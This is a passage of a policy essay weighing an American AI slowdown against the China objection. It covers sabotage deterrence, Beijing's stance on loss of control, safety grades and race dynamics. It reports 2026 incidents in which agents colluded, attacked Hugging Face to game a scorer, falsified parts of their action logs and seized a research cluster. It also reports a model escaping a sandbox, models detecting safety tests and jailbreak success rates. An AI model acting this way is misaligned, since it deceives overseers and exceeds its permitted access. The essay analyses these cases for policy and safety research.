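If a lead is decisive, losing it would be terrible, but pursuing it would also be dangerous. A Chinese government that expected the United States to gain the power to disarm it would have a strong reason to attack first. Mateusz credits this argument to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which points out that racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments understand this, but that a rival that understood it would try to stop the leader. Even the side that expected to win might attack to remove its remaining chance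 of losing.

Alexander finds a similar problem with safety. If AI jumped from roughly human ability to something godlike overnight, its makers would have no time to check whether it still did what they wanted. So a jump that fast would make a lead decisive, but it would also make the AI hardest to control. This argument is weaker if the change takes longer. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the change taking months to years, which might leave time for some testing and still be fast enough to create a large lead.

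Supporters of racing could reply that China might not notice the danger in time. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But he also thinks a change lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A plan that works only if Beijing fails to notice the danger is risky, especially when American politicians keep saying that the winner takes everything.

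The belief that a lead would be decisive could cause a war even if it were false. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders who feared a disarming strike might attack to prevent it, even if the strike was technically impossible. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a RAND exercise about the arrival of human-level AI recommended a more aggressive response when they believed in a first-mover advantage.

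History is somewhat reassuring about open attacks between nuclear powers. The United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s, as Mateusz notes, although it feared that the Soviet Union would catch up. It did attack Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Covert sabotage seems more likely than bombing.

Slowing down wouldn't necessarily make an attack less likely. Kreps and colleagues disagree about this among themselves. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before very capable AI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals under pressure neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, a secretive slowdown could prolong the guessing, which is a good reason to let rivals see what is happening.

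### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang assume that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it.

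Suppose American intelligence found that a Chinese company was about to hand all its research over to AI systems. Washington might warn Beijing, then disrupt the training run with a cyberattack. If the project continued, Washington might damage the power supply or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. Large data centres are good targets because they give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. China could respond to an American project in the same way. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to race ahead.

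MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in name, but under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has the dangerous system rather than in retaliation for its use. To keep a crisis under control, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, to escalate gradually and to verify what the other side is doing.

If the United States could deter China by threatening to sabotage any Chinese project that was about to gain a decisive lead, it could slow down without having to stay ahead to be safe. That would weaken the China objection. The threat could also help enforce an agreement on mutual limits.

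But MAIM conflicts with efforts to protect the American lead. Delaney observes that someone who favoured MAIM should not want data centres to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, because with such security China would see less of what was happening and might have to use missiles instead of hackers. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants very strong security so that China can't steal the models.

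Mazarr and his colleagues make a more serious criticism of MAIM, warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, but nobody can say exactly when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. A country that waited too long might find that its rival's AI could block the attack, so both would be tempted to attack early, on poor intelligence. During the Cold War, by contrast, each side could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first.

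Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that warnings and inspections would reduce it. That is fair if governments come to see a lead as decisive anyway. But if Mazarr is right that advantages will arrive gradually, preparing for sabotage could itself create an emergency. He would rather both countries promised not to attack each other's AI and made their own systems harder to cripple.

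Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one researcher's guesses, but on his figures sabotage is too unreliable to be the main protection for a country that slows down.

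### What would show that a lead is decisive

The clearest sign that short leads were becoming more valuable would be American and Chinese models growing further apart in ability while staying the same number of months apart. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could look for this. If models three months apart began to differ as much as models two years apart do now, short leads would be much more valuable.

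That progress would also have to reach the armed forces. If AI-designed drones still took five years to reach mass production, a lead of a few months would decide little on the battlefield. Even a lead in hacking would give little lasting power if the other country could usually repair its systems before developing the same ability.

Evidence that sensors could reliably track submarines, or that defences could stop a large missile attack, would be more alarming. Governments would keep these abilities secret, but their rivals might respond visibly by building more warheads, dispersing their launchers or putting them on higher alert. Sabotage of data centres, or a rush to build them underground, would be evidence that governments believed a lead was decisive, even if they were wrong.

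## What China's government wants from AI and how cautious it is

China's response to an American slowdown would depend on whether its government is trying to build superintelligence first, whether it fears losing control of AI, and whether it would give anything up to prevent that. The government might race even if it feared losing control, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do. It might also refuse a limit because its main rival had proposed it, even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

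### What Beijing is trying to build

Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that their goal is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Many American politicians assume that Beijing is racing towards it. China's main programmes, a national plan from 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, promote the use of AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Robots are a priority because China already makes many of the parts. The Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

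Some Chinese experts give a similar account. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, describes a meeting in Tokyo where a specialist from a leading Chinese university said that AGI attracts some interest but doesn't drive Communist Party policy. In Di (2025), *China's AI Strategy*, a scholar who thinks AI will be at least as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution still says China's approach focuses on practical application. Academics may prefer to sound reassuring when they speak to foreigners, but the government's priorities fit this account. The one effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is China's attempt to make its own chips. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because a country that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would also start with chips.

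Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek talks about achieving AGI, and Alibaba has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, a blogger who follows the Chinese debate reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Their aims matter to the objection even if the government doesn't share them, because officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to stop a company from trying to build it.

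Chan says that China's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for both attack and defence. That could mean drones and hacking tools, which don't require superintelligence. But security officials also have a reason to want frontier models. On September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An American slowdown wouldn't remove that danger, because those models already exist.

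Beijing's aims could also change. Chan attributes the emphasis on practical uses partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A government that doesn't expect to take the lead in AI has good reason to pursue other goals, and an American pause might make the lead look attainable. In May 2026 the head of a government research institute wrote that Xi Jinping treats faster AI development as a "strategic question" for China (Yu Xiaohui, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Beijing doesn't seem to be organising its AI policy around building superintelligence first, but it might still try if it saw a chance.

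### What officials say about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. A third version, from September 2026, also names loss of control, according to an interview with the AI governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe (Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). These frameworks guide companies and other regulators but are not laws.

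The most authoritative statement comes from Xi, whose line other officials have to follow. On July 17, 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control" (Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). A contributor to Stanford's DigiChina *Forum* on the speech considered the explicit reference to loss of control new. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but that word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is harder to read in those ways. But Xi also urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", without saying which should take priority if the two conflict.

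*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) on November 16. Its author, signing as Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay shows them that human extinction is an acceptable subject to discuss. But the essay is not a government decision, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view.

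The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing down. The essay recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief, but this cooperation would do little to stop an AI from escaping. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), treated the escape of OpenAI's agents as evidence of real danger. It blamed lax American policy and insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

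On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and write safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. It would also push companies to disclose risks and report incidents, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (2026). The commission has great influence over economic policy, so its plans deserve more weight than a commentator's opinion. But Wang was describing work in progress, and China still had no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day.

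Wang also promised transition periods, help with compliance costs, and "sandboxes" where companies could experiment under supervision. At the same briefing, another official predicted that the output of China's emerging industries would double by the end of the decade. The news site ifeng wrote that setting rules didn't mean holding back (ifeng, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*). The plan looks more like an attempt to make rapid development safer than a first step towards slowing it.

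*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists encouraging Chinese statements going back to 2017. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the list, campaigns for an international halt and chose the statements to support that goal. Even so, no government statement on the list offers to slow Chinese AI development. The closest it comes to a limit is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which restricts how countries use AI but not how capable they make it.

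### The reaction to the pacing proposals

On September 10, 2026, a Chinese news site carried a report from the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). Two days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In an editorial, the Global Times dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

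The government responded on September 14. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). These ministries speak for the government, while the Global Times better reflects what nationalist readers like to hear. Neither ministry ruled out a mutual limit in its published remarks.

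Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, reasonably complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while keeping the chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like under those restrictions (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. She had argued in 2025 that the US and China should cooperate against existential risks from AI, so someone can criticise Amodei's proposal and still think the danger is real.

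Other complaints were weaker. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would slow down and that the Americans only wanted others to. But OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August, and it did so again four days after the article appeared. Experts in the same article described both Amodei's slowdown and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as ways of containing China. If both count as containment, the accusation is weak evidence of which terms Beijing would accept.

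The reaction is good evidence that China would reject a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls. It is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to an equal limit on both countries, because the US has not publicly offered one. Later in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI despite the dispute, though holding talks does not commit either of them to a limit.

### Why a freeze looks worse from behind

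An equal slowdown favors the leader. If Chinese models are seven months behind American ones and both countries halt development, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts. If both only slow to half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the present American level. A freeze on new chips would likewise preserve America's chip advantage of about seven to one.

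China faced a similar choice in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground. China had not yet built a bomb. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' monopoly, then tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1996 it signed a ban on all nuclear tests, less than two months after what it said would be its last test. This history suggests that Beijing may refuse a limit that would keep it behind but accept one once it has what it thinks it needs. A country can decide that its nuclear arsenal is large enough to deter an attack, but it is harder to say how much AI capability would be enough if American models keep improving.

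A ceiling on AI capabilities would suit China better than a freeze. If both countries agreed never to build AI above a certain level, and that level was higher than today's best models, China could keep advancing until it caught up with the United States. American officials might dislike the agreement for the same reason. But if Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals, as Chan says, it should give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence alone. A refusal would then suggest that it had larger ambitions or didn't trust the Americans to comply.

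### How much the statements are worth

Parekh is sceptical. The leaders of Chinese AI companies have not written essays about existential risk as their American counterparts have, and Parekh writes that China notes the risks "from the top, and pragmatically ships". Beijing also gives up very little by calling for global governance, which helps it present itself as a responsible power to countries that resent American dominance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 of these countries signed an agreement in July to set up a China-led AI organisation in Shanghai. In the same speech that mentioned loss of control, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Officials could therefore have good reasons to make such statements even if they weren't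 worried.

Safety practice at Chinese companies lags behind this language, and few of the leading ones publish safety test results. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly concern content and cover only services offered to the public. They would not stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents are asked to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. But The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Amodei wants.

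China's government can restrain a technology company when it wants to. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could slow its AI companies too, but its rules so far give little sign that it would do so while they are behind.

One reply to the sceptics is that Chinese opinion is divided and American behaviour could affect which side prevails. In February 2026 a state newspaper published an interview with the scientist Zeng Yi under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026). Zeng has signed a call to pause large AI experiments, and he helps lead China's AI safety institute. People like Zeng will find it harder to argue for patience if the United States insists on racing. In Matthews (2026), *China is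 threatening America in the AI race*, a researcher on China warns Washington against encouraging Beijing to believe that the two countries are in an existential struggle.

The best evidence for this reply is that American pressure has produced a Chinese crash programme before, in chips. China had been trying to build up its chip industry for decades, but Chan says that American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on advanced chips generally, "kicked China’s semiconductor efforts into high gear".

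But that pressure came from export controls, which Amodei and many other supporters of a slowdown would keep. Slowing American research while tightening the controls might leave Zeng's side no stronger. The reply also depends on American restraint making Chinese officials more cautious. Nobody has seen that happen, and the officials might instead see a chance to overtake the United States.

### What Beijing could do to show its intentions

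Actions that slow China down or reduce its influence would be better evidence of caution than speeches or essays in *Qiushi*. The promised AI law will be an early test. It could let regulators stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, or it could cover only products offered to the public. If regulators then delayed Z.ai's self-training model until outsiders had tested it, that would be further evidence of caution.

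Open-weight models are another test of Beijing's caution, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to ifeng, Chinese models' share of worldwide open-model downloads rose to 17.1% over the past year, overtaking the American share of 15.8%. Beijing would give up some of that popularity if it stopped companies from publishing models that are very good at hacking. A company might also keep a model closed to make money or protect its secrets, so keeping it closed would be stronger evidence of caution if the company also let outsiders test it.

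An offer from Chinese officials to limit frontier training in exchange for looser chip controls would show that they were willing to bargain, even if Washington thought they were asking for too much. If the United States offered a limit that applied equally to both countries and Chinese officials would still discuss only weather warnings and disaster relief, it would be much more likely that China meant to press on regardless.

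If China were racing to build superintelligence, there should also be visible signs. The government might order companies to pool their chips, move leading researchers into a closed project or pay for frontier training through the military. An American pause would be the most direct test. If Beijing responded by moving chips from factories and consumer services to training larger models, it would probably be trying to overtake the United States. Chan's account of Chinese aims would look much stronger if factories and consumer services kept their chips.

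## Whether misaligned AI is as dangerous whoever builds it

The objection assumes that if China responded to an American pause with a crash programme and built superintelligence first, it would have enormous power over everyone else. Many critics of racing reply that China would gain nothing if the system escaped its makers' control, because the system would then serve neither China nor the United States.

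### A race that the AI could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that developers don't write a modern AI system's goals but adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence to end up with goals just as far from what its makers wanted, and to be powerful enough to achieve them. Since this would be true in any country, they conclude that whoever builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods will kill everyone.

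The argument in Katja Grace's 2023 TIME essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, needs a weaker premise. One side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but in this case "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully. One of them knows that running might break the ice and drown everybody, but he reasons that Bob might run anyway and that he can run more carefully than Bob. Grace doesn't claim that the ice is sure to break. In her survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, such as extinction.

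The strength of this argument depends on the odds. Suppose loss of control is 99% likely if a careless builder comes first and 97% likely if a careful one does. A win for the careful builder would then raise the chance of keeping control from 1% to 3%. Someone who believed this would have almost no reason to race, so the objection would fail. But if the odds of losing control were 40% and 10% instead, it would matter a great deal who came first.

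Even if every builder were equally likely to lose control of its AI, people could still care who won in the cases where the AI stayed under control. People who fear Chinese dominance have those cases in mind.

The argument is also a stronger case against racing than for stopping alone. If every builder is almost certain to lose control, a Chinese superintelligence is as dangerous to Americans as an American one, and an American halt would only delay the danger unless China stopped too. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. If the odds of losing control instead depend on how much care and time builders take, it matters whether American companies really are more careful than Chinese ones.

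### Safety grades and jailbreaks

Chinese companies publish less about safety than the leading American ones. As of 2025, none of the top 13 Chinese developers had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on six subjects, including testing, safety plans, governance and openness. Another is "existential safety", meaning how well a company is preparing for risks as severe as human extinction. The institute, an American nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, had seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and China's Zeng Yi, assign the grades.

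| Company | Country | Overall grade (score) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F |
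| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F |

The American companies' grades average 1.78 and the Chinese companies' 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is nearly twice the gap between those averages. How reassuring an American victory would be therefore depends heavily on which company won. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they partly measure openness. If the panel is right about existential safety, even the most careful companies are far from ready.

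The best-known test is still the one reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. A common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the department had an interest in the outcome.

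Independent testers have since found a similar weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every harmful request they made directly but complied 98% to 100% of the time when they used simple tricks. One trick was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged. They didn't test American models for comparison.

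Z.ai has done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to help develop working attacks on software when nothing in the request sounded malicious. Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Both models have open weights, so a determined user can remove their safeguards.

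### Misuse and alignment

These tests check whether a model refuses to help a user who wants to do harm. Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers intended, including when no user is trying to misuse it. A model could refuse every harmful request and still pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Failing the tests doesn't show that a model would rebel either, because a perfectly obedient model would fail them all. The 94% result is therefore only weak evidence about loss of control, though a company that leaves a known jailbreak unfixed may neglect alignment too.

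Alignment is harder to test, because testers have to find out what a model will do given the chance, as well as what it can do. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the tests as "still nascent". The institute has tested whether models working as AI researchers would sabotage safety research. In one round, which included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, no model did so unprompted. The institute was more concerned about how models behaved when testers started them partway through an act of sabotage.

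Chinese researchers are studying the same dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. But separate studies with different methods can't show whose models are better aligned.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could tell when someone was testing their safety and changed their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. American models sometimes recognise tests too. A good result from such a model may be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

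### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known alignment failure happened at OpenAI, which has the second-highest grade in the index. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

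METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 8 an agent with an impossible task left a message in a software store that other agents also used. Roughly 1,200 agents came to use the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a method of generating the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the program.

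About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning identified the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked part of the record of their actions, though only in small trials. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

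OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise how significant this was. The company had systems to monitor models' reasoning but wasn't running them on this test. It found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents later took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company didn't discover what they were doing until July 19.

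OpenAI, one of the more careful American companies, lost control of hundreds of agents for days without noticing. This is strong evidence against assuming that an American builder would be safe, but it doesn't show that Chinese builders are equally careful. OpenAI had more capable models than Chinese companies, so it was likely to meet this problem first. It also published an account and let outsiders investigate, whereas a similar incident inside a Chinese company might not have become public.

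A Chinese model has also escaped from a test environment, with much milder results. In August the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had got out of one developed by the British institute, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The model used a configuration mistake to reach the internet and did no direct harm, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. These counts can't show which companies have the worst problem, because a company that looks harder will find more cases.

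One of OpenAI's findings suggests that the danger from today's models depends heavily on how careful their builder is. The ExploitGym test ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its public products. When the company added the ones it uses in ChatGPT, models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would get around controls that work on today's agents, and nobody can test that yet.

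### How racing makes builders less careful

If care makes AI safer, racing is dangerous partly because it gives builders a reason to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

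A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams are equally capable, the less careful one wins. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety precautions in response to the others, until no team can do better by changing its own choice. At that point the most capable team still wins, but it may have given up most of its precautions to do so.

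Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and everyone knows both capabilities. The follower loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, since it considers defeat as bad as disaster. The leader can then afford only as much safety as it has lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With μ = 2, the average over all possible leads is 42%. The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases with the same e and μ:

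| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the risk in every row. With two teams, so does more information, because a team that knows its rival is close also knows that cutting corners could decide the race. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, and Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and halving it to 0.5 brings the 42% down to 23%.

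The exact percentages mean little, because nobody knows the real values of e and μ. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down, whereas neglecting safety can slow a company down too, as it did OpenAI in 2026. But the model shows that a race can produce a disaster even if every team wants to avoid one. The teams in the model differ only in capability, so a Chinese team and an American team would take the same risks in the same position.

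### Whether a leader would use its margin

People who want a long American lead can cite the same model. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 20%. Anthropic's case for a wide lead over China rests on similar reasoning.

But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety, because it gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to. A real company might gain customers, investors and prestige by moving faster. Grace observes that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors might care a lot. So companies may race as if a rival's success would be terrible, even when the public would hardly mind.

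An American lead over China gives a company little room to slow down if another American company is right behind it. Anthropic has retreated from a promise to pause alone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the four now make pausing depend on what competitors do. The companies retreated while the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time for the sake of safety later in 2026, but OpenAI did so only after its agents had escaped. The argument for keeping a lead is much stronger if a law or an agreement requires the leader to use it for safety.

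### What would show how much the builder matters

The most useful evidence would come from running the same alignment tests on American and Chinese models of similar ability. Testers could give agents impossible tasks and a way to cheat, as OpenAI did by accident, then count how often each model breaks the rules and how often it reports that the task can't be done. Outsiders can already do this with Chinese open-weight models, but they would need the companies' help to compare the strongest American models with their controls on and off.

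Governments could produce such comparisons quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The later assessment of Kimi K3 came out within days. If models of similar ability misbehaved about equally often regardless of who trained them, it would be hard to argue that an American superintelligence would be easier to control.

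Companies could also record how often their agents break the rules per thousand hours of work, and let auditors check that they all searched for violations equally thoroughly. Comparing the two countries this way would require Chinese companies to take part. To find out whether companies that are ahead use their lead to work on safety, the same auditors could record how far ahead each company believed it was and how long it held back a finished model for that work.

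It is harder to find out in advance whether any builder could control a superintelligence, but it would help to track how well controls work as models improve. OpenAI could repeat its comparison of agents with and without controls with each new generation of models. If controls that reduced attacks a hundredfold in one generation reduced them only tenfold in the next, despite more work on safety, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If the controls kept working as models became more capable, a careful builder would be more likely to keep control, and there would be more reason to care which country that builder was in.

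## How bad a China-led transition would be, compared with the risks of racing

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, and whoever builds a superintelligence keeps control of it, the case against an American slowdown depends heavily on what China's government would do with the world's most powerful AI. Predictions range from permanent totalitarian rule over everyone to a fairly comfortable life under a government that most people didn't choose.

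### Repression without willing enforcers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei argues that AI would remove a check on how cruel autocracies can be. Autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and most people have limits to how cruel they will be.

Officers' refusals to follow orders have sometimes mattered. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and sent the army in anyway. Two years later a coup in Moscow collapsed after officers refused to attack the Russian parliament. A government with an army of obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about such refusals.

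Amodei describes several tools such a government might have. Millions or billions of armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could break into computers, read the whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. Personal AI companions could spend years shaping their users' opinions. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise the rulers on strategy. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state.

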